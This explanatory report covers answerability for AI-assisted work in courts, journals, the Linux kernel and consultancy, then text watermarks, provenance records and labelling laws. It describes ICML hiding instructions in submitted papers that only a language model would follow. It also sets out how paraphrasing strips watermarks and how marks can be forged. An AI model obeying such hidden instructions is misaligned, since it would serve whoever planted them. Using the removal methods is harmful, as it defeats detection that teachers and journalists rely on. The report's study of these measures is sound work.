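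In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of reports will use AI to write more of them and spend less time checking sources. When an employer cannot see much of the work's quality, a fixed salary and a colleague who reads a sample closely may work better than any payment by results.

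An employer also can't tell from a junior analyst's good reports whether she is learning to check the chatbot's work. The employer may find out only when the chatbot makes a mistake, or when the company needs somebody to review other people's reports. Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design and working out how to verify that systems are correct. People usually learn these skills by first doing simpler work themselves, and AI now does much of that work.

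An employer who wants reviewers in five years has to pay junior staff to do some work without AI now. If a junior analyst writes one report in five without AI, five reports take 18 hours instead of 10. A client paying a fixed fee will not cover the extra eight hours, and a manager rewarded for this quarter's output has an incentive to cut them.

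## Holding people answerable for the result

Answerability means that a person or organisation must correct the errors in a piece of work and bear their consequences, whoever or whatever produced it. An employer may never learn how an analyst produced a market report, but the analyst's name is on the cover. If the report gives the wrong price for a competitor's product, her manager can make her correct it and the client can complain to the firm. Neither needs to know whether the mistake came from her or from a chatbot.

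Answerability often accompanies authorship, disclosure and blame for using AI, but it can exist without any of them.

| | What it concerns | In the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who produced the content | The analyst wrote the argument and a chatbot compiled the prices |
| Disclosure | What she tells others about how she made it | She mentions the chatbot to her manager, or she doesn't |
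| Blame for using AI | Whether the use broke a rule | None, if the firm allows chatbots |
| Answerability | Who must correct errors and bear the consequences | She answers to her manager, and the firm answers to the client |

If an analyst tells her manager that she used a chatbot, he can check the prices in her work, but she still has to answer for any that are wrong. An institution that cannot detect AI use can still apply this rule, because everyone can see who signed the work.

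### Lawyers and invented citations

American courts held lawyers answerable for their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he still fined them because, as Hicks (2026) quotes him in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

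Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases from around the world. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The total number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

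*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the true number of filings containing such material is higher. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom alone.

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes one of the most serious incidents involving fake AI citations. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer who was suing the city filed a brief that cited four nonexistent cases. The city pointed them out about two weeks later. The federal court told her to produce the cases or explain why she couldn't, and she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. She admitted the problem only when the judge questioned her at a hearing.

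The court fined her $7,500, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely for this and other violations, including neglecting clients. She had used AI to draft the brief, but the court could have fined her without knowing that, because the four cases did not exist.

### Journals and the meaning of "author"

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes answerability a condition of authorship. Its *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are responsible for any material that AI helped to produce. The committee also wants authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and says failing to disclose it may count as misconduct. ICMJE (2026) gave AI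 its own section of the recommendations in January.

A journal can hold authors responsible for errors even when they have disclosed using AI. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article that included a picture of a rat with absurdly large genitals and nonsense labels. The authors had disclosed making their images with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Readers ridiculed the picture online, and the journal retracted the article within days. According to the publisher, a reviewer had questioned the figures and the authors had not responded. The journal shared responsibility because it published the figures anyway.

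### The Linux kernel keeps the signature

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers, accepts code changes from thousands of contributors. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for contributors, forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally make the certification. The person submitting the change must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

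The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who decide which patches to accept. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable and also wanted contributors to disclose their tools. An earlier version of the Linux kernel guide therefore asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches made with AI.

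The maintainers soon disagreed about the tag. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one developer proposed dropping the requirement because the data was "flawed at best" and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that he wanted the tag so that he could review AI-assisted patches with that in mind.

In October the Linux kernel maintainers agreed to drop the AI tag requirement (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). They still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the cover letter instead of the permanent record, according to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post.

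Laurent Pinchart, a Linux developer, argued that the project should state its expectations even if some contributors would cheat. OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a heated reply from Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. He opposes any ban on tools and expects contributors to make their best effort and understand what they are doing. The project has therefore weakened its disclosure rule but kept its human signature requirement unchanged.

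### Deloitte's refund

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11, so they answer to clients mainly because of the contract and because they want to be hired again. In 2025 the Australian government published a report for which it had paid Deloitte, one of the largest consultancies, about A$440,000. The report was on the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations.

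Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report Deloitte had written for an Australian government department cited a book his colleague had never written. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

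The government dealt with Deloitte and did not have to find out which employee had used the tool. But holding people answerable in this way makes sense only if errors are discovered, the person who signed the work could have found them, and the penalty falls on the right person.

### Do errors come to light?

This system works unusually well against invented citations. An opponent in court has a strong motive to look for them and needs no expert to prove that a case doesn't exist. Free Law Project, the American non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks lists other errors that are harder to catch, including one that the other side has no motive to point out.

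| Error in a brief | What catches it | Does the opponent gain by exposing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A free search tool | Yes |
| Real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | Yes |
| Case that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | Yes |
| Needless concession or dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No, the opponent benefits from it |

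Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey that found the last kind of error. In that research, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

Better models invent fewer cases, but we cannot tell from a database of court findings how often a brief harms its own side unnoticed. Lawyers can also remove the obvious evidence of an error without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but kept the false legal claims they contained.

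Outside the courts, whether anyone finds an error depends more on luck. Rudge could find Deloitte's errors because the government had published the report and he knew the field. Many consultancy reports stay in the client's files, where a false reference may go unread for years.

A flaw in software or in a contract clause can also take years to cause harm. LPAR complains that, without the tag, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect in the kernel. That would matter a great deal to anyone comparing the reliability of human and AI code, but it matters less for holding people answerable, because the permanent record still shows who signed the patch.

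Naming a person responsible for the work is of little use if that person has moved on or cannot pay. For work whose faults surface late, a client is better off holding the firm answerable rather than the employee, and requiring a warranty or professional insurance that lasts as long as the risk.

### Could the signer have found them?

Suppose a chatbot drafts a brief with 20 citations, and each has a 2% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are real is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A lawyer who files the brief without checking the citations therefore has about a 33% chance of citing at least one invented case. If she checks ten at random, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of the other ten is invented.

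Checking all 20 might take an hour. If her hour is worth $300 and the fine is $7,500, as in the Ohio case, she can compare the two costs. Skipping the check saves $300 but gives her a 33% chance of an error. If the chance that somebody notices is *p*, her expected fine is:

0.33 × p × $7,500 ≈ $2,475 × p

The check is worth her time if *p* is above about 12%, which seems likely when an opponent reads the brief. Unlike a ban, this rule doesn't require anyone to prove that she used AI, and a lawyer who checks her citations has almost nothing to fear from it, whether or not she uses a chatbot.

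The incentive to check gets weaker as models improve. If the chance of an invented citation falls to 0.2%, the chance of at least one in the brief falls to about 4%. Even if discovery were certain, the expected fine would be about $294, slightly less than the hour of checking costs. A lawyer who thought only of the fine would stop checking. The threat of suspension and a ruined reputation should keep many lawyers checking, but an institution cannot assume that penalties it set for unreliable tools will still work for more reliable ones.

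People also misunderstand what their tools do. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her legal AI platform was connected to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked citations itself. She was wrong, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. She could have found the errors by looking up the cases, so it was fair to hold her responsible for them.

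It is harder to say the same of people who represent themselves, who account for most of Charlotin's cases. Many of them use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, and they may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment. A court can reasonably strike out their false citations while reserving heavy fines for professionals.

Being caught also doesn't guarantee that people will check next time. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases after they were caught citing some.

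Some work is too long or too specialised for one person to check in full. An engineer whose AI agent writes thousands of lines of code a day cannot read them all closely. The kernel's guide tells contributors to supply evidence that makes checking faster. When an AI tool finds a bug that isn't trivial, the contributor should try to include a small program that demonstrates it, and must say if nobody could build or test the fix. The guide notes that maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports.

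Medical journals have long had a similar problem with papers by large teams, where a clinician may be unable to check the statistics. The ICMJE's general authorship criteria require each author to be accountable for ensuring that any question about the work is properly investigated. This is more reasonable than expecting every author to find every error, and it would suit a manager who signs a 200-page report that six people wrote with a chatbot.

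### Does the penalty reach the right person?

A client usually cannot judge a brief and depends on the lawyer to get it right. In the Ohio case, the federal court declined to hold the lawyer's client in contempt, but courts cannot always spare the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who, as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, ended the case in the other side's favor. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, which rewards the checking that the system needs.

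A fine may be a poor remedy for the person harmed. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony for a client's appeal. A fine punishes the lawyer but does not give the client a competent brief. Some fines also go unpaid. The Cleveland lawyer had agreed to pay hers at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

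Several people may sign or approve the same document, though some have much less opportunity to check it than others. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge held him answerable but less at fault than the others, which is a sensible way to treat someone who signs with little time to check.

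Employers are less likely than judges to draw such distinctions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when automated systems they had little control over fail. Their taking the blame protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though their control panel had given them misleading information.

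A junior analyst can be in the same position. Suppose her manager tells her to use a chatbot and gives her two hours for a report that used to take ten. She catches most of the chatbot's errors, misses one, and loses her job when the client complains. Her name was on the report, but the manager chose the tool and set the deadline. If the firm keeps that arrangement, the next analyst will make similar mistakes.

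It is fairer to hold people answerable for what they control. The firm answers to the client for everything. Inside the firm, whoever sets the deadline should answer for allowing enough time to check the work, and the analyst should answer for checking it properly within that time. In its 2024 opinion on AI, the American Bar Association similarly told managers of law firms to set clear policies and train their staff. Junior staff also need to be able to refuse to sign without being penalized. Firms can easily promise this, but it is hard to verify that they keep the promise.

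### Why it suits workplaces better than exams

Suppose a history student hands in an essay with accurate dates, real references and a well-supported argument, and accepts responsibility for every sentence. The lecturer finds no errors to hold her answerable for, but a chatbot may have written the whole essay and she may understand none of it.

A client who buys a market report is paying mostly for accuracy, but a university cannot judge from an essay's accuracy whether the student can weigh historical explanations. Stricter penalties for errors would make essays more accurate without producing better evidence about students. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because a student who does no thinking will have fewer errors to answer for. The same problem arises at work when a manager uses the analyst's reports to decide whether to promote her.

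Holding students answerable for their work still has a modest use in coursework. A lecturer can deduct marks for false references and warn students that "the chatbot got it wrong" is no excuse. To get evidence of competence, though, she has to ask the student to explain and defend the essay in person, which amounts to an oral exam.

### Judging a peer review by its quality

Journals and conferences often cannot tell whether a researcher or a chatbot wrote a peer review of a submitted paper. In a September 2026 post, Terbeck proposed judging a review by its quality, regardless of how much of it a human typed. Ansari, who tested the post, finds the idea plausible but under-examined.

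The case for holding reviewers answerable for the result is strongest when a review finds a fault. If a reviewer points out that a drug trial has no proper control group, the editor can check the paper, and the criticism is equally useful whether it came from a chatbot or a professor. The editor also knows who submitted the review, even when the authors do not, and can stop inviting someone whose criticisms are regularly wrong.

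Reviews that approve a paper are much harder to judge. A careless review that misses a fatal flaw may read like a careful review of a sound paper, and the flaw may stay hidden for years after publication. Errors come to light far less reliably in peer review than in court, where an opponent is looking for them. Three reviews may also each be good, but if the same model wrote them all, they may miss the same problems, leaving the editor with something closer to one opinion than three independent ones.

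The quality of a review also doesn't show whether the reviewer kept the manuscript confidential. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a submitted manuscript is the authors' privileged communication, and reviewers and editors should not upload it to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. A reviewer could paste an unpublished discovery into a consumer chatbot and still produce an excellent review. A journal therefore needs a rule about where manuscripts may go, though the review will rarely show whether the reviewer followed it.

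The big machine-learning conferences of 2026 did more than judge quality. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required reviewers to disclose their use of language models and made them responsible for what they submitted. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the conference's reviews in full. The company has a commercial interest in such estimates, though its detector does well on unedited AI text.

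The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers at the same time. Under the stricter one, reviewers could not use language models at all. Under the other, they could use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers linked to them had agreed to the strict policy and then used AI. The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers' files that only a language model would follow. They punished the breach without first checking whether the reviews were good. That was a mistake on Terbeck's principle, since some of those reviews may have been useful. But authors could ask for the strict policy, and reviewers had accepted it. Ignoring the breach would have defeated the purpose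 of that choice for authors who wanted a human judgement or did not want their unpublished work in a chatbot.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took the opposite approach for its 2026 conference and added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones. An editor who can get a competent AI review in minutes gains little from a human reviewer who submits another one. She still needs a judgement that the reviewer will defend, so a journal that adopts Terbeck's principle could respond to a review that only praises a paper by asking the reviewer which result they doubted most and why.

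## What watermarks and provenance records can still do

The conference that caught its reviewers using language models did so by hiding instructions in the papers it sent them. Companies that run AI models can hide a pattern, called a watermark, in every text their models write. Several began doing this in 2026, mostly because European law now requires it. A program can look for the watermark, whereas the detectors that universities have argued over have to guess from the style of the prose.

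### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one of the likely ones. Often several would do equally well, and a watermark uses that freedom. The clearest scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software takes three steps:

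1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token.

The lists change at every step, so the word "grey" may be on the green list after one word and on the red list after another, and a reader notices nothing. When only one next word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus is too small to change the model's output.

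The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the lists again, counts the green tokens in a text of T tokens, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count. If a text has 200 tokens and half of the vocabulary is green for each one, a person writing without the key will use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A marked text with 130 green tokens has a z of 30/7.1, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which human text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

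Suppose a student then rewrites parts of the text and the green count falls to 115. Now z is 2.1, and the detector does not flag the text. The university could lower the threshold to 2 to catch her, but it would then also flag more than 2% of human-written texts.

Longer marked passages are easier to detect. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, z is 3.0 for 100 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 6.0 for 400. Mixing a marked passage with unmarked text lowers z. If a student includes those 200 tokens in a 2,000-token essay and writes the rest herself, z for the whole essay is only about 1.3.

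This method has an advantage over detectors that judge style. The key assigns the colours at random, so a student with a narrow English vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to use green tokens, provided the detector counts repeated phrases only once. The false positive rate is also known in advance. At a rate of three in 100,000, the teaching centre's estimate of 223,500 wrongly flagged first-year essays would drop to about 670.

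### The marks in use in 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, is the best-known scheme in commercial use. When a model would normally use a random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey", SynthID-Text generates that number from the key and the preceding few words, rather than giving green words a fixed bonus. The model still picks each word about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match the key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of this method and that its internal tests found no effect on the quality of the text.

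According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now applies worldwide, including to older Claude models, although some of those may not carry it reliably when a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union within weeks, but not elsewhere by default. Businesses that build on its models can switch the mark on. Most ChatGPT text that a lecturer in Manchester or Ohio sees will therefore probably carry no mark.

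OpenAI reported that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in August that Anthropic had published no false positive or miss rates, which a teacher would need to decide how much weight to give its mark.

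Most teachers cannot check for a watermark. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic lets educational organisations apply for access to its detector. Each company has a separate key, so a lecturer would have to check each essay with every company, and still could not rule out the use of a model from a company that offers no detector.

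Outsiders can't easily confirm which models carry a mark either. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's without the key. He had the model copy a sentence containing a run of digits and then choose one of four words. If the output is watermarked, changing the digits should shift how often the model chooses each word.

Ten versions of the test detected no mark in a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned version found a clear shift in that model and none in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. One of those two showed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking it. Desyatirikov still calls his planned test inconclusive, because the model refused some requests much more often than others and because an unmarked open model showed a shift of the same size. A university has to rely on Anthropic to say which models it marks.

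### Can a watermark survive a determined user?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can be strong, meaning impossible to remove without clearly damaging the text. The proof holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the scheme, but it rests on two assumptions:

- **A judge of quality.** The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original question.
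- **A source of small changes.** The attacker can keep altering the text at random, with a reasonable chance each time of keeping its quality, and can reach the whole range of good answers by doing so.

The argument is roughly that a watermark with few false positives can cover only a small share of the good answers to a question, since otherwise it would flag many texts that people wrote themselves. Someone who makes repeated small changes to a marked answer, keeping only those that do not make it worse, will therefore move from one good answer to another and almost certainly reach one without the mark.

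A student only needs the final text to be another essay that would get the same grade, even if it doesn't mean the same as the original. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because better models are also better at judging quality.

They tested the attack on text from Llama 2, an open model, under three watermarking schemes. The average z-score for Kirchenbauer's scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the scores for the other two also fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the altered texts only slightly worse. The test used short news passages from a small model, and the theorem doesn't establish how much effort removal takes in practice. OpenAI's figure of 17% suggests that it takes little.

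Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that a weak watermark still has uses. It has to survive only a defined set of changes, and at a minimum it identifies copied and pasted text. It can also make cheating less convenient. One in eight British undergraduates put unedited AI text into assessed work, and in those cases a watermark with a strict detection threshold would be better evidence than any judgement of style.

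It is unclear how long students would keep pasting chatbot text. The Next Web observes that the watermark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate", since a second model can rewrite the text and probably remove it. Once students learn that one chatbot's text is traceable, the careful ones will switch tools or reword the text, and the university will mostly catch students who are careless or who didn't think they had done anything wrong.

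Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and Kevin Meyer notes in a sceptical blog post, *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, that the text it produces has no watermark by default. Meyer also describes research showing that someone who collects enough watermarked output from a model can learn to put the watermark on text the model never wrote.

Hardly anyone has a reason to forge a watermark on a student's essay, but a politician embarrassed by a genuine leaked memo would gain a lot if it seemed to come from a chatbot. A public detector makes forgery easier because a forger can test each attempt, so companies that open their detectors to teachers make the watermark less reliable for everyone.

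### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

Suppose that nobody has removed or forged anything and that the detector makes no mistakes. The history lecturer receives five essays.

| How the student made the essay | Is there a mark? | Whose argument is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted in a marked chatbot's essay | Yes | The chatbot's |
| Wrote it in Turkish and had the chatbot translate it | Yes | The student's |
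| Wrote it in English and had the chatbot correct the spelling | Probably not | The student's |
| Took the thesis and outline from the chatbot and wrote every sentence | No | Largely the chatbot's |
| Pasted in an essay from an unmarked model | No | The chatbot's |

A watermark shows that a particular company's model probably chose some of the words in a text, but not how the model came to choose them. Anthropic says that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A lecturer who treats a mark as proof that a student didn't do the thinking would therefore punish a student who wrote an essay in Turkish and had Claude translate it. The lecturer would also miss a student who took the whole argument from Claude but wrote it up in their own words.

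Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office could watermark its own press releases as AI work just by having Claude clean them up. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves too few of the model's choices in the text for the watermark to be detected. Both can be right, depending on how much the model rewrites.

Suppose a model edits a text of 2,000 tokens and, as before, 65% of the tokens it chooses are green. If it changes 100 tokens, z is about 0.7, too low for the detector to flag. If it rewrites half the text, z is about 6.7, far above the threshold. An employee who asks a chatbot to "tidy this up" rarely knows in advance how much it will rewrite.

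The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, and 100 of those came unedited from models that watermark their output. A perfect watermark detector flags only those 100. AI wrote 200 of the remaining 900, or 22%, compared with 30% before the check. If a style detector wrongly flags a student's essay, she therefore can't clear her name by showing that it has no watermark.

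A clear watermark in an essay is strong evidence against a student's signed statement that she used no AI. It hardly matters whether the chatbot wrote, translated or rewrote the essay, because the statement would be false in each case. The panel still needs to know the detector's error rate, and it should ask the student first, since somebody else may have edited or translated the essay for her.

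### Signed records

A provenance record can be attached to a file rather than embedded in its wording. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use the standard.

When a program creates a picture, it computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds a statement such as "made with Claude", and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the picture hasn't changed since. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a record of its history. OpenAI says in its help pages that such metadata generally gives more context than a watermark, and recommends using both where possible.

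Format conversion, re-saving and screenshots can all strip signed records, according to Anthropic. The records also do little for essays, because they are attached to the file and are lost when a student copies the text into her own document. Watermarks survive copying but contain very little information.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its content is truthful. A camera will sign a photograph of a computer screen just as it signs a photograph of a street, and a word processor that certified essays as "typed by hand" would also certify one that a student had copied from her phone.

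### Certificates of human authorship

Marks on AI text give honest writers no way to show that their work is human, so some organisations offer to certify it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Writers can display the logo if they declare that a person wrote the text, though the scheme allows minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. A false declaration breaks the terms of the licence. Declaring human authorship has the same strengths and weaknesses as disclosing AI use.

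Jerry Falade, the novelist whose agents withdrew his book, needed evidence that a suspicious reader would accept, and a logo was not enough. The stronger the evidence, the more privacy he would have had to give up.

| Basis of the certificate | What it can miss | What the writer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's word | Any AI use the writer hides | Nothing |
| Drafts and version history | Text copied from another device, or invented drafts | The privacy of unfinished work |
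| Keystrokes and screen recording | A phone beside the laptop | A record of every working hour |
| Film of the writer, the room and every device | Ideas from a chatbot the evening before | Privacy at home for weeks or months |

Calling work "unaided" means claiming that the writer had no help at any point while working on it. To support that claim, a record has to cover the whole period in which help could have arrived, and a record of how someone works over weeks is surveillance. An institution that has ruled out surveillance can still keep records that respect the writer's privacy, but those records can't prove that the work was unaided. Even the film in the last row wouldn't prove it, because it cannot show where an idea came from.

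A program could analyse a student's typing on her own laptop, delete the data and send the university only a signed verdict. This would be much less intrusive than handing over the logs, but the program would still track her for weeks. She could also tamper with it, or retype AI text from her phone. To prevent both, the university would have to lock down her laptop and watch her through a camera.

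A supervised test avoids the dilemma because the supervision lasts only an hour or so, but a university that relies on one gives up trying to prove who wrote the essay.

### What the labelling laws require

Three sets of rules matter most, and they apply to different people.

| Law | In force | Whom it binds | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers of generative AI | Mark audio, images, video and text so that machines can recognise them |
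| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Those who use AI to publish | Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after an amendment in 2025 | Large providers, with duties for platforms and camera makers to follow | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Providers, online platforms and people who post AI content | Add visible labels and metadata, including for text |

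The December date in Europe comes from the same 2026 amendment that postponed the rules on high-risk systems. It gave older AI systems four extra months to comply, which have now run out. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can meet the duties. The code is voluntary and adds nothing to the law, but for signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code is now formally recognized as adequate. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

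The rules leave out some text that matters to teachers. According to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, the drafters and major providers settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because marking would harm the quality of shorter texts. The United Nations University confirms that the code excludes such passages, so it doesn't cover many short exam answers and discussion posts. Article 50(2) also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, although the copyright research centre CREATe points out that providers can still mark edited text.

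None of these duties falls on a student who hands in an essay or an analyst who sends her manager a report, because neither of them provides an AI system or publishes anything. China's measures come closest to binding ordinary people, since users must declare AI content they post online, but a university's submission page is hardly a public platform. California's law does not cover text, and the United States has no federal marking requirement, according to CEPA, a think tank.

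Students and staff do have a contract with the AI company. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that providers must use their terms of service to forbid users from removing the marks. A student who rewords a chatbot's essay to hide its origin may breach those terms, but the university cannot enforce them.

Employers that publish need to take more care. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that Europe's list of public-interest topics doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing or letters to individual clients, but that public reports on consumer safety, public health or the economy need a closer look. If the analyst's firm publishes an AI-written outlook on inflation, it may have to label it. European law lets the firm omit the label if a person has genuinely reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, so for published text, human responsibility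 can take the place of disclosure.

### The uses that remain

Marks are most useful for checking public media, especially pictures and sound. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, and people had used the checker in its Gemini app 50 million times, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer public checkers for some file types. A journalist who finds a mark on a photograph of a supposed explosion has good reason not to publish it as news. If she finds no mark, she still has to verify the picture in the usual ways.

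People can also use signed records voluntarily to support their own claims. A photographer can show the credential her camera attached to a disputed picture, and the shots she took just before and after it. This works best when the claim is narrow, such as "this file came from this camera on this date". As with writing records, a competition or employer that accepts signed records should draw no conclusion when someone has none.

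Watermarks also allow statistics on large collections, where no single person is accused. One argument in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) was that if the top five providers marked their output, regulators could at last estimate how much of the content on social media comes from AI. A university could do the same with a year's essays. If *o* is the share the detector flags, *f* its false positive rate and *d* the share of AI essays it catches, the true share is:

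(o − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the detector flags 9% of essays and has a 1% false positive rate. If it catches 80% of AI essays, AI wrote about 10% of the total. If students edit so much that it catches only 40%, AI wrote about 21%. The university doesn't know which catch rate is right, so the estimate is useful mainly as a minimum. Even a change from year to year is hard to interpret, since students may have switched to a tool that leaves no mark. The university should also run the checks on anonymous copies, so that nobody can turn the statistics into a list of suspects.

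Finally, marks make honest labelling easier. A company whose chatbot writes thousands of product descriptions can switch on OpenAI's mark, and some businesses can already use Anthropic's detector to check their own Claude text. The same tools could help a manager find which pages of a long report a model drafted, so she can check the figures there first. The analyst who wrote the report has little reason to remove a mark if nobody will hold the use of AI against her.
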